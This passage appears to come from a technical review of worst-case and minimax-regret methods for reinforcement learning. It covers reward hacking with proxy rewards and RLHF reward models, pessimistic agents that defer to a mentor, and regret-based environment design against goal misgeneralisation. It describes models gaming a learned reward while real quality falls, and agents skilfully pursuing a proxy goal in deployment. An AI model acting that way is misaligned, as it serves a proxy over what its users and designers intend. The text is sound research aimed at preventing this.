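$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a} d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\left(\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right)^2.$$

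The new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is then at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This comes from splitting the true reward into a part that follows the written reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part has size $r$ and contributes $rg$. The second has size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the adversary can choose its direction freely. Removing the part of the change in behaviour that earns the written reward leaves a change of size $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The adversary does the most damage by pointing the uncorrelated part of the reward directly against this remaining change.

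At a correlation of 0.5, a policy with a written gain of 0.8 and a divergence of 1 has a guaranteed gain of $0.5\times0.8-0.87\times0.6=-0.12$, so it could be worse than the reference policy. At a correlation of 0.9, its guaranteed gain is 0.46. The break-even correlation is 0.6. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a maximin agent should switch from it only to a policy with a positive guaranteed gain.

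The maximin method resembles an earlier one by Laidlaw and colleagues, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). In the same units, ORPO maximises $g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It penalises every change in behaviour, including the part that earns the written reward. When the correlation is low, ORPO also penalises change less than the maximin method does. If both objectives give the written gain a weight of 1, the penalty at $r=0.5$ has a weight of 0.87 in ORPO and 1.73 in the maximin method. At $r=0.9$ the weights are nearly equal.

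The researchers compared the methods on language model training and on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and tomato watering. The tests come from earlier work, and in each one the written reward differs from the true reward. All figures below are gains over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. The worst-case figures exclude trajectories through states that the reference policy never visits.

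| Task | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −1.04 | 1.25 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomato | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The maximin method did better than ORPO in the worst case on all five tasks, but earned a lower true reward on three. On the pandemic task, ORPO's policy earned a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is the failure both methods are meant to prevent.

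Some of the improvement came from better estimates of how the policy's visiting frequencies differ from the reference policy's. Both methods need these estimates, and the researchers gave the network that produces them much more thorough training than it had in the original ORPO. When they gave ORPO the same improvement, its worst case rose to −8.8 on the glucose task and to −1.1 on the tomato task. The tomato result was better than the maximin method's.

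The maximin method's worst-case score is below zero on every task, although keeping the reference policy would have scored exactly zero. Training therefore did not find the maximin policy on any of these tasks. The method reduced the possible damage, in some cases enormously, but none of the trained policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

The designer also has to choose $r$. The researchers tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which is somewhat circular, because $r$ is supposed to describe how good the written reward is. They also suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of states whose true reward is known and using the lower end of the confidence interval.

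### Ratings of a language model's answers

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If training continues long enough, the scores often keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

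In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) build the candidate set around the reward model. For each prompt, a candidate is any list of rewards whose differences from the learned scores add up to at most a budget $\delta$. They minimise the largest regret over this set.

Suppose a prompt has $n$ possible answers with learned scores $\hat r_i$, and the policy gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The adversary can do the most damage by spending its whole budget on raising the reward of one answer. It picks the answer with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, meaning one that scores well but that the model rarely gives. The largest regret is

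$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The best policy follows a "water-filling" rule with a threshold $t$. Every answer except the top-scoring one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score is above $t$ and zero otherwise. The top-scoring answer gets the remaining probability. As the budget grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability.

Applied to the same set, the maximin rule maximises $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. It penalises the model for relying heavily on any one answer, regardless of how that answer scores. For three answers with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, the two rules give these probabilities:

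| Budget $\delta$ | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.43, 0.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the maximin rule whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even if its scores are off. With a budget of 0.5 and correct scores, the regret policy earns 0.94 and the maximin policy 0.90. If the reward model swaps the top two answers, the regret policy earns 0.86 and the maximin policy still earns 0.90.

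A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to their scores. The bonus is largest for the answers the adversary would be most likely to pick. The budget also grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, since the reward model is probably less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

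In the experiments, the policy was a language model with half a billion parameters, and a larger reward model stood in for true quality. The regret method improved true quality by 1.43 at its best point. GRPO and PPO, two standard training methods that don't hedge, reached 1.27 and 1.20. The maximin version reached only 0.79, which shows that a worst-case method can do worse than not hedging.

The regret rule alone does not explain the advantage over standard training, because a version that gave the whole bonus to the single most threatening answer in each group reached 1.17, less than either standard method. The researchers also used the larger reward model to tune the method's settings, though never to train the policy directly. A developer without such a model would have to collect more human ratings to do the same tuning.

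This method hedges against errors in the reward model, but not against disagreement between users. Because expected reward is linear, only the mean reward across users matters. If 90% of users want brief answers and 10% want detailed ones, with the same payoffs as in the original corridor, the policy that maximizes mean reward always gives brief answers.

A designer can instead treat each group's reward as a candidate goal and train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. With the same payoffs as in the corridor example, the model would give medium-length answers, worth 0.6 to everyone. The calculation is the same as for a hidden goal, but here both goals are real, so serving the smaller group badly is certain to leave some people worse off. The probabilities now stand for group sizes, so ignoring them is a judgement about fairness between the groups. If the model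 can tell which group a user belongs to, it does not need to compromise.

### When the set is too large

A larger set is more likely to contain the true goal, but it leaves the agent with fewer safe options. In the language-model example, the water-filling policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible answers as the budget grows, and nearly all of those answers are gibberish.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent with an adjustable candidate set. The agent has a posterior over models of its environment, including the rewards. It adds models to the set in order of decreasing probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set. In the corridor, a threshold of 0.85 leaves only goal A in the set, so the robot goes to A, while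 a threshold of 0.95 adds goal B, so the robot waits at M.

They use this agent to prove a result about events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a model that matches the real environment until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Past observations can't count against this model, because it predicts them just as well as the true one does. If the set includes it, any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case return of zero. The agent therefore avoids causing the event, even if the designer never thought of it. The probability that the agent never causes it on its own is at least

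$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the model in which the event is disastrous. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a threshold of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%.

The argument applies to good events as well as bad ones, because the first cure for a disease would also be unprecedented. With a high enough threshold, every useful action may have a worst-case return of zero, leaving the agent no basis for choosing among them. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent then hands the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted policy. It also defers at random, more often when it believes the mentor could do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

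The agent can do more than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives one half. However high the threshold, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the agent requires too much computation except with very simple models. The proofs also require the real rewards to stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent runs out of acceptable plans only finitely often.

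An agent without a mentor does not have this option. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett (2003) found in experiments that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, in which the agent values an action as if, at each later step, it would take the worst action with some probability and the best action otherwise.

The traffic task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives more recent evidence. Under the true reward, the reference policy scored −1,004. The maximin policy scored −750 with an assumed correlation of 0.3, but −1,428 with an assumed correlation of 0.1. Part of this loss must be a failure of training, because the agent could have avoided it by keeping the reference policy. Assuming a very low correlation makes training harder, since the objective is then mostly a penalty the agent has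 to estimate.

Adding knowledge about the reward can reduce this problem. One variant of the method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The worst-case gain over this smaller set was 0.20 on the traffic task and 0.65 on the pandemic task, so these policies were guaranteed to improve on the reference. They also earned more true reward than the policies trained on the larger set, 16.5 against 12.7 for traffic and 3.65 against 1.25 for the pandemic.

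Better information from the designer can also shrink the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with a worst-case planner that protects the agent while it is still learning.

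### When the set leaves out the true goal

If the true goal is not in the set, the guarantee no longer applies, and the designer cannot detect this from the calculation. A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.9 would conclude that the policy in the earlier example gains at least 0.46, but if the true correlation is 0.5, the policy could lose 0.12. Assuming too low a correlation is safer. For a policy with a positive written gain, the worst case improves as the correlation rises, so a guarantee worked out for 0.5 also holds at 0.9.

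The guarantee from the smaller set of weighted features can fail if those features don't match the true reward. In the traffic task, the true reward depended on commuting time, but the written reward used speed. In the pandemic task, the written reward left out political costs. When the researchers recalculated the worst cases using the true reward's features, the guaranteed gain of 0.20 in the traffic task became a loss of 0.12, and the gain of 0.65 in the pandemic task became a loss of 0.17. The worst cases for policies trained on the larger set barely changed, because their training had not relied on a list of features. But they were already negative, at −0.06 for traffic and −1.11 for the pandemic, so the smaller set still gave the better worst case on the pandemic task, even with the wrong features.

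Other methods can lose the true goal in less visible ways. If an expert falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best return, the true reward fails Huang and colleagues' test, so a tolerance that is too strict removes the goal the designer wants to protect. Cohen and Hutter's agent must start with the true environment among its models and have a threshold high enough to keep that environment in the set.

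In inverse reward design, the choice of features can exclude the true goal before inference begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and whose reward is a weighted sum of the three. Probably no choice of weights would reward the target, mildly penalise grass and strongly penalise lava. Taking more samples from the posterior would not help, because every sample would still be a weighted sum of the same three colours.

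## Training in the situations where two goals come apart

In the methods described so far, the designer is unsure of the true reward function. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is right, because the agent may rarely encounter training situations where the true goal and a proxy require different actions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then require the same moves, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner earns almost as much as one that learns to find the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still runs there skilfully, but the corner is empty.

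Unlike the robot in the corridor, the mouse can see where its goal is, so a single policy can be best in every maze without compromising between goals. Planning for the worst case is instead used here to decide which mazes the mouse should practise in.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the first academic study devoted to the problem, found that more varied training could reduce it. In one test, on a platform game called CoinRun, separating the true goal from the proxy in 2% of the training levels was enough to do this. The researchers did not try smaller shares.

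Making the agent more skilful is no substitute for training on such levels. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased estimate of the reward. A better model of the environment would only help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Distinguishing levels

A *level* is one complete configuration of the environment, which for the mouse means the walls, its starting point and the position of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by what happens to an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly:

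- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the true goal.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, the mouse can satisfy the proxy by running to the corner and staying there, so the level is distinguishing. If walls cut off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns 0 and the mouse can't learn from it.

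The definition treats the two goals differently because the designer wants to know whether training can penalise pursuing the proxy. It also requires only that at least one of the policies that are best for the proxy does badly. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, all policies are equally good for the proxy, including those that happen to reach the cheese.

Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ the larger share in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this increase a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. The shift is dangerous when $p_{\text{train}}$ is near 0 and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ is near 1.

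### What a small tolerance allows

Training rarely finds the best policy in a large environment, so both main theorems assume that it stops at a policy whose score is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The theorem about ordinary training assumes returns between 0 and 1. If $p_{\text{train}}\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and its average return there falls short of the best possible by more than $p_{\text{deploy}}\,C$.

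The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, the policy acts in a way that is best for the proxy but loses more than $C$ under the true goal. In every other level, it acts in any way that is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the true goal. In training, it loses return only in the distinguishing levels, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most $p_{\text{train}}$. Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.9. The policy then loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but more than 0.9 in deployment.

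This theorem shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. Training can produce either the bad policy or a good one with a similar score, depending on what the network learns most easily.

The other theorem concerns a policy whose largest regret over all levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. Let $G_\theta(\pi)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal. Then

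$$\max_\theta G_\theta(\pi)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_\theta G_\theta(\pi')+\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon.$$

The minimum is zero because the mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can combine the best behaviour for every level. The policy therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any deployment that uses the same levels. The argument doesn't depend on the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to know what it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return for every possible mix of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

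The two theorems use the same tolerance, but it is much harder to achieve for the largest regret than for the average. Ordinary training would give a similar guarantee if it were accurate enough. An average regret of $\varepsilon$ in training ensures an average of at most $\varepsilon/p_{\text{train}}$ over the distinguishing levels. If those levels make up one in a thousand, guaranteeing that their average regret is below 0.05 would require an average regret in training below 0.00005. Minimax regret avoids this by letting an adversary make the rare levels common. The guarantee weakens if the adversary can miss levels whose regret is up to $\delta$ higher than what it finds, because the policy's regret may then be as high as $\varepsilon+\delta$. An adversary that never finds the distinguishing levels may miss almost all of the regret.

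### How an adversary designs the training levels

Training on randomly generated levels is called *domain randomisation*. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed letting an adversary choose the levels instead. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and the adversary looks for settings where the agent's regret is high.

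Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. An adversary builds levels, and a main agent and an antagonist attempt them. The antagonist's return minus the main agent's return estimates the main agent's regret. The main agent learns to reduce this difference, while the adversary and the antagonist learn to increase it. The adversary gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail. If finishing faster earns more, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't, so the levels become harder as the main agent improves.

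Dennis and colleagues prove that if the main agent and the team of the other two networks each play a best reply to the other, the main agent has a minimax-regret policy. In their tests, PAIRED agents solved two unfamiliar, human-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained by domain randomisation solved neither.

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build whole levels by trial and error, which is slow. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced it with a search through random levels that keeps the useful ones in a *level buffer*. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added a step that edits those levels. The combined method, ACCEL, repeats the following steps:

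1. Generate random levels, run the current policy in them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Add the levels with the highest estimated regret to the buffer, replacing those with lower estimates.
3. Draw levels from the buffer, run the policy in them, train it on the results and update the estimates.
4. Make small random changes to the levels just used, run the policy in the new versions without training it, and keep those with high estimated regret.

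Robust prioritised level replay, the method of Jiang and colleagues, omits the editing step. Both methods draw levels from the buffer using a weighted average of two distributions, one favouring levels with high estimated regret and the other favouring levels whose estimates are old (*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2022). Regret has the larger weight, and in the mouse experiments age had a weight of 10%.

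Suppose the mouse always runs to the corner. A level with the cheese in the middle of the maze then has high regret, so it enters the buffer and the mouse practises in it repeatedly. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese there, the level's regret falls and other levels replace it.

Training on random levels as well weakens the guarantee on the policy's largest regret. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share $p$ of training uses levels chosen for high regret and the rest uses random ones, the largest regret of the policy at equilibrium exceeds the smallest possible by at most $2(1-p)$ times the range of returns. This gap is zero when all training uses the chosen levels. When half uses random levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

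Editing relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. If so, editing one good level leads to many others that random search would seldom find. Parker-Holder and colleagues found that agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar mazes, compared with less than 80% for agents trained with replay but no editing.

### Estimating regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates. The practical one is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return. The other subtracts the same average from the true maximum return, which a search algorithm computes from the level's layout. Designers could not compute this maximum in most environments, so the second estimate stands in for better estimators that may come later.

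The two estimates can differ greatly for a misgeneralising agent. Rewards in these experiments shrink by 0.1% per step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. If the mouse ignores it, the regret is 0.98. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese in that level, its best return there is 0, so the practical estimate is also 0. The adversary would then discard the level as useless, even though the mouse needs to train on it. The practical estimate works only if the agent occasionally succeeds by luck or did so earlier in training.

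### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods in three maze environments, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting keys eagerly is nearly the right thing to do when they are scarce, but if there are plenty, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

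| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100% for comparison. After 200 million training steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, each agent was tested on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly in these levels when the share was below the value in the last column. They still did well in the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong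 goal.

The regret-based methods usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced the right behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested. When one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the published settings imply that a 200-million-step run generates about 16 such levels. Domain randomisation uses each one once, while ACCEL can keep them and fill its buffer with edited copies.

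An experiment with different editing rules supports this explanation. In the main tests, edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers instead made each edit reposition the cheese, putting it in the corner as often as the random generator did, ACCEL lost much of its ability to copy rare levels and performed worse.

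The practical regret estimate worked poorly in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, and the estimate misses much of the regret. The adversary did not favour these levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Editing seems to have worsened the result by producing more levels with misleading estimates. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in the same environment.

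The researchers also tried an adversary that minimised the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable under most settings, compared with about 18% of the usual random levels. The agents failed even in the usual levels, which illustrates the maximin rule's trouble with unattainable goals.

### How far the experiments go

All methods trained on the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods used more computation because they also ran the agent in levels just to estimate its regret. They took about twice as long. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish. There, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of one in a thousand when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based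 methods did after 200 million, or roughly 600 million including the steps used to estimate regret.

The thresholds in the table depend on details of the design. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and gave the cheese's position only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, even domain randomisation was somewhat robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many distinguishing levels another agent would need, though the comparison between methods still held.

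Maps of the mouse's performance for each position of the cheese also showed that some agents did well with most positions but failed when the cheese was in a few particular cells. Such a policy has a high maximum regret, so these methods had not found a minimax-regret policy even where their average results were good.

### When some regret cannot be removed

The guarantee that regret stays below $\varepsilon$ assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If the agent sees only part of it, some regret may be unavoidable, and an adversary that maximises regret can keep choosing levels where training cannot reduce the regret.

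*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. The best it can do is toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1 whichever arm holds the goal. This is the corridor problem without a waiting point. Regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes. The agent has nothing left to learn from these, and it may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

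Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but with a larger bound. The agent may lose up to $\varepsilon$ plus the difference between the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst levels and in deployment. Adding T-mazes to a set of ordinary mazes would raise the bound for the ordinary mazes by 1, which is more than the agent could lose there. If a designer trains one agent both to hedge between hidden goals and to pursue visible ones, the hidden goals could therefore take up nearly all of the training.

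Beukman and colleagues play the game in stages. After the agent reaches minimax regret, they fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has been choosing. The adversary must then choose from the remaining levels, and the agent learns only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. Each stage preserves the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret in the remaining levels.

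The test was a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and in others it has to guess, with stakes ten times as high. Guessing at random in those levels has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Agents trained by replay alone learned to guess, and did so even when they could see the answer. Agents trained in stages always chose the right lever when they could see it, and guessed as well as the replay-trained agents when they couldn't.

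Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have high unavoidable regret, and they note that stagnation had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels. They could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

### Reaching the equilibrium

The theorems about PAIRED and level replay apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may never do. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a method that provably converges. The adversary chooses probabilities $y_\theta$ for a fixed list of levels, and the game is

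$$\min_x\max_y\ \sum_\theta y_\theta\,G_\theta(\pi_x)+\tau H(y),$$

where $x$ stands for the agent's network parameters, $H(y)$ is the entropy of the adversary's choice and $\tau$ is a positive weight. The entropy term keeps the adversary from concentrating on a single level and gives it a unique best reply to each policy. If the adversary adjusts much faster than the agent, training approaches a stationary point. This may not be the best policy overall, so even this result doesn't guarantee the small tolerance that protects the mouse.

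The version Monette and colleagues tested departs from the theory in several ways, such as by replacing levels in the list during training. In a standard set of small mazes where they could calculate regret exactly, it did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. On a harder benchmark, it beat earlier methods only when the adversary maximised *learnability* instead of regret.

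If an agent solves a level with probability $q$, the level's learnability is $q(1-q)$. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system that generates machine-learning research tasks, uses learnability in its starting code for environment design. It describes learnability as more empirically motivated than regret, for which the case is theoretical. For goal misgeneralisation, a drawback could be that learnability is low on levels where the agent usually pursues the wrong goal. If the mouse reaches cheese outside the corner only 1% of the time, those levels have a learnability of about 0.01, although the mouse's regret on them is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the approaches that researchers had not yet studied for this problem.

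### What the reward and the levels must provide

The mouse experiments assume that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the two goals, but designers are most likely to make mistakes in situations they rarely think about. In the lava example, an adversary that searched for high regret under the written reward would give the agent more practice at crossing lava whenever that was the quickest route. A designer who doubts the reward in unusual situations therefore also needs the methods for uncertain rewards.

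The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the random generator never made any, the main versions of both regret-based methods couldn't find them. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still prevented misgeneralisation, with either estimate of regret. This worked because the designer had allowed the cheese's position to vary, and an adversary can't explore differences that the simulator leaves out.

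The training levels don't have to include every situation the agent will meet. In another test, the cheese in the distinguishing training levels was always within a limited area around the corner. The regret-based methods still produced some agents that fetched the cheese from anywhere in the maze, while domain randomisation did badly however large the area was. For cases where no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

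*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) has since extended environment design to pairs of tasks and levels, so the adversary can vary both. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, base new levels on a summary of what the agent can already do and use a generative model to reduce the number of interactions between the agent and the level designer. They measured general performance, not whether agents pursued a proxy, so their results don't show how well regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralisation in larger environments.

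Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system would also make a better adversary. Their results suggest that this depends on the regret estimate. With the practical estimate in Keys and Chests, ACCEL's more powerful search did worse than replay without editing.

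## How an agent that hedges between goals behaves

In the original corridor, the robot could hedge only by compromising, such as by waiting at M. An agent that acts over many steps may also learn more about its goal by getting an answer to a question, watching a person, or being told to stop. This changes how it should act while it is still unsure.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot can ask which room the person is in before it sets off. The answer is always right, but asking reduces its reward by $c$. The robot then goes to the right room, so it earns $1-c$ under either goal.

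| Cost of asking | Average-goal robot | Maximin robot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Asks | Asks |
| Between 0.1 and 0.4 | Goes to A | Asks |
| Above 0.4 | Goes to A | Waits at M |

The average-goal robot can already get an average reward of 0.9 by going to A, so an answer can raise its average by at most 0.1. The maximin robot can guarantee only 0.6 without asking, so it will ask if doing so reduces its reward by no more than 0.4. The minimax-regret robot has the same limit, because asking has a regret of $c$ and waiting has a regret of 0.4. Both hedging robots therefore ask whenever $c$ is below 0.4, and then serve the true goal fully.

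The difference is larger if the answer can be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. When the average-goal robot hears "B", its probability for A falls from 0.9 to 0.69, which is still above 0.6, so it goes to A. Since no answer would change what it does, it shouldn't give up any reward to ask. A maximin robot that follows the answer earns 0.8 on average under either goal, so it will give up as much as 0.2 in reward to ask.

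But the maximin robot must stick to this plan after it hears the answer. Both goals are still possible, so if it works out the worst case again, entering the named room has a worst-case return of 0. It would then wait at M, having given up some return for an answer it doesn't use. An average-goal robot doesn't have this problem, because updating its prior and planning again leads to the actions it had planned from the start.

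### Keeping goals within reach

Both maximin and average-goal robots have reason to avoid doors that lock behind them, because they may later learn which room was the right one. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep options open. In the corridor without a waiting point, the maximin robot tosses a coin and enters a room even if the door will lock behind it.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that knows only a prior over reward functions until someone announces the true one. They prove that its best policy before the announcement balances the mean reward it collects against its ability to serve whichever goal the announcement reveals. If the announcement comes with probability $p$ at each step, the designer can find this policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

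$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

and a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the mean reward, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$ once the agent knows that $R$ is the true reward function.

Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of 1 for every step in the correct room and 0.6 for every step at M, and the doors lock behind it. Room A has a 0.9 probability of being correct. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average-goal robot should still wait at M unless the chance of an announcement is below about 3% per step, in which case it should enter A at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards matter less, and the threshold rises to about 33%.

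*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants on puzzles with doors, keys and gems. One averages the effort of reaching each goal over its beliefs about what the user wants. The other draws one goal at random from those beliefs and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the averaging assistant kept both reachable, while the random one was less safe. But on a problem where the assistants' inferred beliefs were wrong, the averaging assistant failed and the random one sometimes helped.

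The averaging method also fails to value asking about the goal, because it scores each action as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards.

### Choosing which questions to ask

When many rewards are unknown, the agent has to decide which to ask about. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state and action. Each time, the agent asks whether one of these rewards is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range.

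The simplest strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. A better strategy is to multiply the range for each state and action by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the witness policy that would beat it, takes that action in that state, then ask about the reward with the largest product. Learning about a reward that affects neither policy can't reduce the current regret, however uncertain that reward is.

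On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the better strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and its policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50. It asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 68% of the original, compared with 16% for the strategy that always halved the widest range.

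In a test on allocating computing resources between two servers, the method that uses the witness policy asked questions about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, whereas a version based on the maximin policy asked about 68%. The corridor example suggests why the maximin version asks worse questions. It considers only the places its own policy visits, so if that policy waits at M, the questions would focus on the value of waiting, which is already known. The witness policy goes to one of the rooms, so the other method asks about that room.

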